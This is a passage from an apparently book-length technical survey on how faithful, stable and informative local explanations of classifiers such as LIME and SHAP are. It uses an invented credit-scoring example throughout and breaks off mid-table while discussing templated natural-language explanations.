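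Another approach is to explain the predictions of a classifier that people can read, then check whether the explanations name the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for text in 2016. Velmurugan and colleagues adapted the test to tables, using one decision tree for each of six datasets. They counted the features on the tree's path to a prediction as the "true" features for that prediction. Recall is the share of true features that the explanation includes, and precision is the share of the explanation's features that are true.

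| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, diabetes data (8 features) | 0.998 | 0.940 |
| Recall, student results (58 features) | 0.802 | 0.990 |
| Recall, income data (104 features) | 0.756 | 0.992 |
| Precision, range over six datasets | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

LIME missed more of the true features on the two datasets with the most features. Velmurugan and colleagues suspect that LIME's instability caused this.

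The near-perfect recall on the diabetes data is less impressive than it looks. The researchers measured recall on the explanation's top features, taking as many as there were levels in the tree's longest path, or two thirds of all features if that path was too long. The diabetes tree had five levels, so they took five of the eight features, and five picked at random would already have a recall of about 0.63.

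The list of true features can also include features that made no difference to the prediction. A tree may check somebody's age, for example, when the prediction would have been the same at any age. Like the 2016 test, this one ignores the sign and size of the weights and needs a model that people can read.

### Removing features

Removal tests work on any classifier. Change the features that the explanation ranks highest, and see whether the output moves. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a version called Faithfulness Estimate, which compares the changes in the prediction with the attributions and runs from −1 to 1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a related measure, faithfulness correlation:

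Corr( f(x) − f(x without S), sum of the attributions in S )

S is a random, fixed-size set of features, and "without" means replacing those features with baseline values, such as averages. The measure is high if removing the sets with the largest total attributions causes the largest falls in the output.

The spam filter shows how much depends on the size of S. LIME with equal weighting and KernelSHAP both gave "free" and "prize" 0.25 each and "click" 0.1.

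| Words removed | Sum of attributions | Fall in spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| free | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| prize | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| click | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| free, prize | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| free, click | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| prize, click | 0.35 | 0.6 |

The correlation is 1, the best possible score, if we remove one word at a time, but −1, the worst possible, if we remove two at a time, even though the explanation and the filter are the same in both tests. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so the score in the first test is perfect even though the attributions of "free" and "prize" are too small.

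Removing a feature has no obvious meaning in tabular data. If an income is missing, the classifier will fill in a value or treat the gap as an extreme number. Velmurugan and colleagues changed the values instead. They first moved the important features within the range that the explanation treats as relevant, such as LIME's bin, which should leave the output about the same. They then moved them just outside that range, which should change the output. On three tree-ensemble classifiers, SHAP did better on the first test and LIME on the second. LIME still scored only 0.11 to 0.50 on the second test, so the edges of its bins were poor indicators of where the classifier's output would change.

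The same researchers also tested models that predict numbers, such as house prices. On every dataset, both LIME and SHAP scored exactly 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. The changes were probably too small to move a case to another leaf of the tree, so the predictions stayed the same and any explanation would have received these scores.

Which method does best can even depend on how the features are changed. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* reports tests on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from country data. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best at identifying features that don't matter when the researchers set features to zero. When they added a little random noise instead, the best methods were those based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes slightly.

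### Whether the measures agree

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes another measure, which builds a predictor from the explanations and tests it on new cases. The paper ranks four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, and compares the rankings with those from older measures. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity, a measure that uses small random changes to the input. The measures seem to be related, but somebody choosing an explanation method would often get a different answer depending on the measure.

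*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. But similar scores don't prove that an explanation is right. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found two methods that ranked features quite differently, with a similarity of 0.68, but had almost the same fidelity scores.

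### Explanations as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* offers a reason for all this disagreement. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients, do the same thing. Each one finds the linear model g that best imitates the classifier f around a case:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

This resembles LIME's own objective. Here ξ is a random perturbation of the case x₀, ℓ is the mismatch between f and g, and E is the average over perturbations. The methods differ only in how they perturb the case and how they measure the mismatch. For example, the plain gradient uses tiny changes, while LIME switches whole features off.

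The paper then proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs, then an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well still has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For the spam filter, every weighted sum of the three words misses the correct probability by at least 0.125 on at least one of the eight emails. A surrogate that is perfect near the original email must therefore be off by at least 0.125 somewhere else, and the one from the worked example is off by 0.5. So we can't ask for the best explanation without saying which changes to the case we care about.

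If the classifier is linear, d is zero and a method could recover the classifier exactly. The paper treats exact recovery as a minimum requirement, which LIME fails for continuous features. Suppose a classifier adds 1.5 points for every £1,000 of debt. For an applicant who owes £12,000, the gradient gives the classifier's actual rule, 1.5 points per £1,000. A version of LIME that switches debts off by setting them to zero returns 18 points, the weight multiplied by the input. The paper therefore recommends gradient methods for continuous features and methods such as LIME for yes/no features.

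That advice is sound for somebody who wants the classifier's formula, but an applicant who wants to know how much her debts added to her score may find the 18 points more useful.

### What attributions reveal about nearby cases

People often use attributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions from a large group of methods can be no better than guessing for this purpose. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

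- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output.
- **Linearity:** if the classifier just adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline case to the one being explained.

The refused applicant's SHAP value for income is +4 even though her income adds nothing to her score, because the average applicant's income lowers the score by four points.

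In a different classifier, each extra £1,000 around her income might lower the risk score by one point, and in another it might increase the score by one point. Both can give her income a SHAP value of +4, as long as the effects at other incomes keep income's average contribution four points below hers. She therefore can't tell from the +4 whether a raise would help, hurt or make no difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. A user looks at an attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature and that it falls. Specificity is the share of correct answers when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the share when the second is true, each for the least favourable classifier. Somebody who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 50% on both. The theorem is that

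specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so a user who is right 70% of the time in one situation can be sure of being right at most 30% of the time in the other. The result applies to continuous features and to any family of classifiers flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. The proof works like the income example. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, such a family includes a classifier that has both.

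The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete, but Bilodeau and colleagues included a version of it in their experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections, then checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but in many cases they didn't, and every method was close to chance on images. This version of LIME drew its samples from a narrow bell curve around the case and used no bins. Default LIME compares the applicant with people in distant bins, so it may well do worse on such local questions.

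### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first released in August 2025 and revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a reader learns anything about the classifier from an explanation that the reader couldn't learn from the prediction. To answer it, they compare three sets of functions.

1. F contains every function that the classifier could be, given what the reader already knows. She may know, for instance, that it is a decision tree.
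2. F_predict contains the functions in F that give her the output she received.
3. F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation she received would also be correct.

An explanation is "non-trivial" if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. Even the remark about one more penny of income meets this condition, because it rules out trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's income. Günther and colleagues therefore add a stricter test, which takes a random sample of other cases and compares the patterns of outputs that the functions in each set could produce for them. The explanation is informative if, for some sample size, there is some chance of drawing a sample for which F_explain allows fewer patterns than F_predict. Otherwise it is uninformative.

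Suppose a bank uses only continuous features, such as income and debts, and an applicant knows only that its classifier is some decision tree. If she receives her score and her SHAP values, the SHAP values don't help her work out how the bank would score ten other random people. Any ten scores are still possible. Her SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income to the last fraction of a penny. Ten random people almost certainly share none. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny leaf with any score, without changing her SHAP values.

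| Explanation | Uninformative if the classifier could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable (smooth) function, even with a limit on its steepness | both steepness and curvature have known limits |
| SHAP | any decision tree, or any sum of trees that each use one feature | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor that is right less than 100% of the time | any decision tree | the tree has a known maximum depth |
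| Anchor that is always right | – | the classifier is any decision tree |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or steepness has a known limit and the reader also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | the classifier is any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function |

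The proof for gradients is similar. We can take any smooth function that gives the applicant her score and bend it in a tiny region around her until it has the slope that the explanation reports. If the region is small enough, nobody in a random sample will fall inside it, so the outputs for the sample stay the same. Limiting the function's steepness doesn't help, because the slope can still change direction within a tiny distance. Limiting its curvature too keeps the slope roughly the same for some distance, which rules out some outputs for people nearby.

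Always-correct anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative because they make a claim about a whole region. If the approved case nearest to a refused applicant is a certain distance away, the bank would refuse everyone closer than that. In practice, though, most counterfactuals may not be the nearest, and those that aren't are uninformative.

Günther and colleagues prove that when one explanation is uninformative in these settings, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). Clearer wording also can't add information that the explanation lacks.

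Günther and colleagues prove no theorem about LIME, so it is unclear how far their negative results apply to it. They list LIME among the methods that compute variants of gradients, and they say that many of these results carry over to anything derived from the gradient itself. But LIME's weights come from the classifier's outputs for a few thousand samples, some of them far from the case being explained, rather than from the gradient.

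If the classifier could be any smooth function, this makes little difference. A flexible enough function can give those samples the required outputs and still give any outputs at all to other people, so LIME's weights rule out nothing about those people either. But LIME can do better than a gradient for simpler classifiers. Günther and colleagues consider almost linear functions with tiny wiggles. The gradient is uninformative for these functions because at any one point it may reflect only a wiggle. A surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood averages out small wiggles and recovers roughly the right slope, so the negative result for gradients on this class can't simply be applied to LIME.

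### Are real classifiers simpler than the theorems assume?

An obvious objection is that nobody uses classifiers like the ones in these proofs. A credit model doesn't have a tiny leaf for each applicant or a slope that reverses within a fraction of a penny. The impossibility results hold because the family of possible classifiers includes such functions, and a reader who considers them very unlikely may still learn something from an explanation. Günther and colleagues accept part of this objection and leave to future work the study of readers who rule functions out with high probability rather than with certainty.

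Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues also partly support the objection. LIME and gradients did better on tables than on images, and the researchers suspect this is because networks trained on tables can be quite simple.

But a model has to be very simple before its simplicity helps. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the functions axⁿ − x, which have a single feature and a single unknown number, a. If a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitable, the sign of any complete and linear attribution is wrong about the direction of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The networks on which SHAP did little better than guessing were small and trained in the usual way on real data.

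Explanations that are informative in the formal sense can also have very little practical use. For trees of limited depth, the proof relies on the number of leaves being limited. A tree with four levels has at most 16 leaves, so a sample of 16 other people is enough for the explanation to rule something out. One of the trees that Velmurugan and colleagues trained had 28 levels, for which the same argument requires about 268 million people. The random forest in the caffeine example combined 50 trees of depth five, and could have up to 250 levels if written as a single tree. Its SHAP values are informative by the definition because the depth is limited, but no one could collect a sample large enough for this argument.

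The objection therefore works only for someone who has reason to believe that the classifier is simple around the case in question, and an applicant usually has no such reason. Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about the classifier's complexity or stability, an idea they later developed into explanation cards.

A bank can also check directly, because it can query its own classifier as often as it likes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can reliably reveal whether a feature matters near a case, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, if changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect this over 90% of the time, without false alarms. By the same formula, five queries are enough for a single feature. The number of queries needed rises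 steeply when many features change together, but most applicants' questions are about one or two. To find out whether any raise that leaves the refused applicant below £80,000 would help her, the bank could try every whole-pound income from £30,000 to £79,999, and all 50,000 queries would return 52.

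## Where LIME misdescribes the classifier

LIME's weights can misdescribe a classifier in two ways. They can be wrong on average across runs, and they can vary from one run to the next because LIME draws its perturbed samples at random. Drawing more samples reduces the variation but not the average error. The average error is also harder to notice, because rerunning LIME repeats it.

### Errors on a linear classifier

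LIME can misdescribe even a linear classifier, although its surrogate is also linear. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that each feature's average LIME weight is then proportional to the classifier's slope for that feature, so features that have no effect on the classifier get weights close to zero. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. They tested LIME on 10x₁ − 10x₂, treated as a function of ten features, eight of which have no effect. With 10,000 samples and a bandwidth of 1, x₁ got a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, though the two slopes are equally steep. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to zero.

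The refused applicant's debts show how this happens. Suppose a classifier adds 1.5 points for every £1,000 of debt, and applicants' debts follow a bell curve with an average of £10,000 and a standard deviation of £4,000. Her £12,000 falls in the bin from £10,000 to about £12,700. As before, her weight for debts is based on the difference between the average debt inside her bin and the average outside it. Here that difference is multiplied by 1.5 points per £1,000, and samples closer to £12,000 now count more in both averages.

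| Bandwidth | Average inside her bin | Average outside | Weight for debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | £11,300 | £9,570 | +2.6 |
| About £2,800 | £11,350 | £11,350 | 0 |
| £2,000 | £11,390 | £11,850 | −0.7 |

Her debts are in the upper half of the bin, so the closest samples outside it are the ones just above £12,700. As the bandwidth narrows, those samples pull the outside average up until it overtakes the inside one. The weight then turns negative, as if larger debts lowered her risk. In general, the weight vanishes when

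bandwidth² = s² · (x − m) / (m − μ)

where x is the case's value, m is the midpoint of its bin, and μ and s are the feature's average and standard deviation. This can happen only if m lies between μ and x.

Garreau and von Luxburg use the actual distance between a sample and the case. Default LIME only counts how many bins differ, so this disappearance can't occur for a classifier that adds up its features. But someone who switches to actual distances, hoping to make LIME more local, may encounter this problem.

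Default LIME shares another error from the same analysis. The surrogate treats everyone in a bin alike, so with a very wide bandwidth it scores the applicant as if she owed £11,300, about one point too low. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the gap between the surrogate and the classifier at the case being explained settles around a value that is generally not zero. They expect LIME to do worse on more complicated classifiers.

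### Neighbourhoods that are too wide or too narrow

If the neighbourhood is very wide, the surrogate has to approximate the classifier everywhere at once, which a short weighted sum can't do if the classifier is complicated. The spam surrogate that weighted all emails equally had this problem.

Narrowing the neighbourhood does not always fix this, although a small enough piece of a smooth curve looks straight. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) varied the bandwidth on a random forest that classifies wines, with LIME's bins switched off. Every weight in the explanation became zero when they lowered the bandwidth from the default of 0.75 to 0.1, and the features changed order when they raised it to 100.

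The zeros arise because LIME generates its samples before weighting them. The samples don't move when the bandwidth shrinks, so soon none is close enough to the original to affect the fit. In the spam example, a bandwidth of 0.1 would give an email with one missing word less than 10⁻⁴³ times the weight of the original. LIME is then effectively fitting a line to a single point, and the slight shrinkage towards zero in its final regression, normally harmless, determines the coefficients.

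There may be no single bandwidth that works well for every case. Gaudel and colleagues looked at three cases from a neural network that classifies stars by how their brightness changes over time. The best-fitting bandwidths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a simple logistic regression on the same data, one bandwidth suited every case.

### Images with half their patches missing

For images, LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, so a typical sample is missing about half the picture. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the distance between such samples and the original photographs was about 0.7 times the size of the photograph, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. Turning half the picture black would give roughly the same distance, since √½ is about 0.71.

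LIME gives more influence to samples close to the original picture, but this doesn't help if it draws none. With 20 superpixels, only about one sample in 50,000 is missing at most one of them, and the software draws 1,000 samples by default. LIME's weight for a superpixel therefore mostly describes what it adds to a picture that is missing many others. The classifier may respond quite differently when only that superpixel is missing.

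LIME's weights also depend on the replacement colour. If LIME paints hidden patches black, a patch that was already black doesn't change, so it gets little weight even if the classifier relies on it. Tan and colleagues also point out that replacing patches only moves the picture towards the replacement image, so the samples cover one side of the neighbourhood.

### Interactions between features

A weighted sum can't represent two words that matter only together, as in the spam filter example. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a worse case, in which LIME gives weight to a feature that has no effect on the decision. The classifier uses one linear formula when a certain feature is negative and a different formula, with different features, when it is positive. Both LIME and SHAP can credit features from the formula that the classifier didn't use, even if all the features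 are independent and the calculation is exact.

Suppose the bank starts every applicant at 30 points. It adds 12 points if an existing customer has missed a payment, or 14 if a new customer has large debts. Half of all applicants are existing customers. The refused applicant is an existing customer who missed a payment, so she scores 42, and her debts do not affect her score.

| | Missed payment | Large debts |
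|---|---|---|
| Fall in her score without it | 12 | 0 |
| LIME weight, default bandwidth | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| SHAP value | 6.75 | 1.75 |

LIME gives her debts almost as much weight as her missed payment. Unlike her, some of the people in its samples are new customers, for whom debts matter a great deal. SHAP makes a smaller error for a similar reason, since it averages over situations in which the bank doesn't yet know she is an existing customer.

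As a remedy, Amoukou and Brunel group cases for which the same features matter and report each feature's importance within the applicant's group. If the grouping works, an existing customer would learn that missed payments matter and debts don't. But the method measures importance by how much worse predictions get without a feature, so she wouldn't learn whether the feature counted for or against her.

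### Bins and impossible applicants

Bins can produce even larger errors. At the original invented bank, an income of £80,000 or more lowers the score by 20 points, and income otherwise has no effect. Suppose the top quarter of incomes starts at £72,000, and two people apply who are identical to the refused applicant except that one earns £71,900 and the other £72,100. Both score 52, and a small raise would not change either score.

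Default LIME gives income a weight of +5.3 for the applicant on £71,900, the same as for the original applicant, and −16 for the one on £72,100. Four in five samples in her bin earn £80,000 or more and get the 20-point reduction, so the average reduction in the bin is 16 points, while nobody outside the bin gets any reduction. The surrogate scores her as a typical member of the bin, at 36 instead of 52. A letter based on these weights would wrongly tell her that her income had counted strongly in her favour.

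LIME also introduces error by drawing each feature separately. It can create a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The training data included no one like that, so the classifier's output for such a person could be almost anything, but the surrogate is still fitted to it. If many of the samples are impossible people, the surrogate's weights partly describe how the classifier treats them rather than real applicants.

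Drawing only realistic samples isn't a full remedy, because it brings back the ambiguity between the missed payment and the late fee. 

Researchers have tried to make LIME's image samples look natural. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) presents LILI, a method that fills hidden patches with photorealistic content instead of a flat colour. Each method explained each of 100 images ten times, and the paper measured how well the ten rankings of the most important superpixels agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Ordinary LIME averaged 0.889, LILI 0.852, and LIME-G, an earlier method that also fills in patches, 0.723. Realistic samples didn't make the explanations more repeatable, but they may still make them more faithful, which this test doesn't measure.

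### Different runs, different lists

The simplest test of stability is to run LIME repeatedly on one case. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data, then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 samples each time, and recorded the top five features. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order changed between runs. The other two features varied from run to run.

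Zhou and colleagues blame both the random samples and Lasso, which chose the five features one at a time. If two features are nearly tied, a slightly different set of samples can change which one Lasso chooses, and each choice affects the later ones.

Some of this variation reflects a real tie. In the spam example, "free" and "prize" have exactly the same effect. If LIME could list only one word, it would choose between them more or less at random, and taking more samples would not change that. The fault would be in showing one word without mentioning that the other did equally well.

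Tan and colleagues found more severe instability in images. They ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the top 20 superpixels using the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, which corresponds to only about 11 shared superpixels out of 20.

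This figure probably overstates the problem for people who use LIME's default settings. Tan and colleagues used the software's bandwidth of 0.25 but measured distance by the number of hidden superpixels. With that measure, a picture with one hidden superpixel gets about a ten-millionth of the original's weight. With the software's cosine distance, a picture with half its superpixels hidden still gets about half the original's weight. The agreement of 0.889 for ordinary LIME in *Inpainting Insights* also suggests that LIME can be fairly stable on images, although the two papers use different measures.

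Stability also depends on the classifier. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) calculates a stability score for LIME explanations of several credit models trained on the same German data. The score was 0.791 for a random forest and 0.636 for LightGBM, another method that combines many decision trees. So even if LIME was stable on somebody else's model, a bank can't assume it will be stable on the bank's own.

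### Nearly identical cases

Two nearly identical applicants would expect similar explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure this similarity by comparing each case's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. On their scale, 1 means the weights are in the same proportions. For a neural network with four hidden layers, LIME with a linear surrogate scored 0.976 on house prices in Ames, Iowa, but only 0.654 on images of handwritten digits.

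A low score sometimes reflects a real difference in how the classifier treats two similar applicants. Applicants with debts of £9,999 and £10,001 are almost identical, but the invented bank's classifier treats them differently, so their explanations should differ. But the classifier treats the applicants on £71,900 and £72,100 identically, and only LIME's bins separate them. To tell these cases apart, the bank has to query the classifier for both applicants in each pair.

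### Different methods, same case

One might compare a doubtful LIME explanation with another method's, but the two may disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal disagree about whether bankruptcy made the refusal more or less likely.

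The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order, and with what sign. Almost all of them thought that the numbers themselves couldn't be compared across methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, four of which look only at the top k features:

| Measure | What it counts, as a share of k |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k lists |
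| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same position and sign |

The remaining two compare how the methods order any chosen set of features. For the original refused applicant, the exact surrogate and SHAP put debts and the missed payment in opposite orders. With k = 2, feature and sign agreement are both 1, but rank agreement is 0.

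Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to two tabular datasets, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For methods that use random samples, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used well over the recommended number, so random sampling alone does not explain the disagreements they found between methods.

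One table covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features and a label from COMPAS, an American system that scores the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of the seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on the other table, which had twenty features about loan applicants.

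The methods disagreed even more on the news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top eleven words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well when both used the same superpixels, with a rank agreement of 0.85. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is practically zero.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the neural network trained on the COMPAS data. They saw at least some disagreement in 96% of their answers, although the researchers had chosen pairs with varying levels of agreement. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method and participants had to choose between them, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another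 third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity.

Disagreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they measure different things. For the applicant on £72,100, SHAP gives income +4, the same as for the original applicant, while default LIME gives −16. A small raise would have no effect. Averaging the attributions, as Pratama and Tseng's credit system does, wouldn't help her, because the result, −6, describes nothing that the classifier does. The two methods can also agree and both be wrong, as in the example with new and existing customers, where both wrongly credited the applicant's debts.

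*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training the classifier itself so that explanation methods agree about it. This lets a developer control disagreement, but two methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

### Making LIME repeatable

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME, short for "stabilized LIME", decides how many samples to draw while it runs. Each time it has to choose a feature, it tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it draws more samples and starts again. The number it needs is roughly

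new number = old number × (Z_α / Z_p)²

where p is the current probability that the order is due to chance, α is the probability that the user will accept, and Z is the matching point on a bell curve. With 1,000 samples, p = 0.2 and α = 0.05, S-LIME would draw about 3,800. An upper limit stops it from running forever when two features are tied. Tan and colleagues criticise the method for greatly increasing the computing time.

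DLIME, a deterministic variant of LIME, removes the randomness by grouping the training cases into clusters and fitting the surrogate to real cases near the one being explained. *ITL-LIME* (2025) extends this idea to small datasets by borrowing real cases from a related, larger one. In its tests with a deep neural network on one dataset, repeated runs of LIME had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for S-LIME and 1 for both DLIME and ITL-LIME. However, DLIME's surrogates matched the classifier less well than ITL-LIME's.

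Tan and colleagues' GLIME changes how LIME draws samples. One version, GLIME-Binomial, hides patches less often, so most of its samples are ones that LIME would count heavily. In theory, it approaches the same weights as LIME with far fewer samples. At a bandwidth of 0.25, it gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples.

That result is somewhat doubtful because, by the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial at this bandwidth hides each patch with a probability of about one in nine million. If the experiment used the formula as printed, nearly every sample was the untouched photograph, which may be why the lists were stable. At wider bandwidths this problem disappears, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME.

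### Repeatable but wrong

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Explanations that change on every run are hard to trust, and Zhou and colleagues call stability the most important property of any explanation technique. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, mistakenly treats a stability score close to 1 as a sign that the surrogate is a good local approximation.

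More samples bring LIME closer to its own long-run average, but that average can be far from the classifier. The spam example has only three words, so LIME can use all eight possible emails instead of a random sample, and every run gives the same answer. With equal weighting, that answer still understates the effect of deleting "free" by half. Similarly, with unlimited samples, LIME would give income a weight of −16 every time for the applicant on £72,100.

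Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's results show the same thing on real data. They compared a linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, a decision tree with gradual cut-offs that is trained the same way as a neural network. Stability here is the similarity between explanations from repeated runs.

| Data | Linear: stability | Linear: R² | Neural tree: stability | Neural tree: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
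| California house prices | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Breast cancer | 0.997 | 0.527 | 0.991 | 0.785 |
| Ames house prices | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |

On the California data, LIME with a linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time, but the surrogate reproduced only 30% of the variation in the neural network's outputs. A surrogate can be stable because it is too simple to follow the classifier. Checking an explanation therefore requires measuring stability and fidelity separately. *ABLE* (2025), which presents another method for building local models, lists them as distinct requirements.

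Earlier studies that Krishna and colleagues cite also showed that people can deliberately make post-hoc explanations look harmless when the classifier is not.

### Making the surrogate fit better

The neural decision tree improved R² on seven of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's eight datasets. The linear surrogate did better on the eighth, the Ames house prices. The tree takes more computing time, and its explanations varied more between runs, most of all on the handwritten digits. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also replaces the linear surrogate with a more flexible one, called HF-LIME, whose outputs were significantly closer to the classifier's than LIME's were on every dataset and classifier tested.

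But more flexible surrogates are harder to put into a sentence. A linear surrogate gives the applicant one number for each feature, while in a tree the effect of one feature can depend on her other features. The tree may be more accurate, but it takes longer to explain.

Gaudel and colleagues kept the linear surrogate but drew samples closer to the case, so that a narrow neighbourhood still contains something to fit. Their method fades a patch slightly towards black, for example, instead of hiding it completely. The bandwidth sets how far the patch may fade, and all samples count equally. This method is also called s-LIME, but here the "s" stands for "smoothed". Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use "sLIME" for Zhou and colleagues' method, which draws enough samples to make the list of features repeatable.

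As the bandwidth shrinks, the weights approach the classifier's slopes instead of collapsing to zero. This works well for smooth classifiers, but the slope of a decision tree or random forest is zero almost everywhere, so there the method has little to offer. It also doesn't work for text, because nobody can delete a third of a word and expect the classifier to understand the rest. Gaudel and colleagues compared average R² after choosing the best bandwidth for each method:

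| Classifier and data | LIME | Gaudel's s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Small neural network, diabetes | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Deep neural network, brightness of stars | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Random forest, COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree, COMPAS | 0.36 | 0.34 |

R² depends on which samples it covers, so checking an explanation against the features the classifier is known to use gives stronger evidence. For the logistic regression on COMPAS data, LIME found 52% of those features and Gaudel's s-LIME found all of them. For the decision tree, LIME found 65% and s-LIME found 66%.

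GLIME has a similar version for images, GLIME-Gauss, which adds a little random noise to the photograph and needs no replacement colour. Its surrogates had a higher R² than LIME's at every bandwidth tested. Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate from 1 to 5 how well explanations of wrong predictions revealed the reasons for the error. LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. The participants couldn't check those reasons against the network, so the ratings mostly measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

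The best variant is hard to identify. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants in their survey. Many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, and those that include an earlier variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available. BayLIME stabilises the weights by combining the samples with prior beliefs about which features matter, so wrong beliefs can bias the result.

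A bank choosing among these methods would do better to test them on its own classifier than to rely on published averages. For example, it could reject the weight of −16 for the applicant earning £72,100 by querying the classifier with a few slightly different incomes.

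## What is lost when weights become sentences

Even if a bank has weights that match its classifier, it has to put them into words. The simplest way is to use a template, which is a set of fixed sentences with gaps that a program fills with feature names, values and numbers. A template can't make up a feature, so when its output misleads people, the cause is usually wording that somebody chose in advance.

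Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, used templates to turn one LIME explanation of a credit refusal into text. (NLG is natural language generation, the automatic writing of text from data.) They tested whether people understood the text better than a table of the same weights.

### One refusal in numbers and words

The classifier was a neural network trained on the German credit data, a set of 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made in the 1970s. Its accuracy was 0.737. Approving everyone would have scored about 0.70, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid as agreed.

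Forrest and colleagues kept the first fifty applicants out of the training data and chose one of them as the case to explain. In their table, a plus sign means "towards giving credit", the opposite of what it means in the invented bank's weights.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | in debit | −0.409 | greatest contribution |
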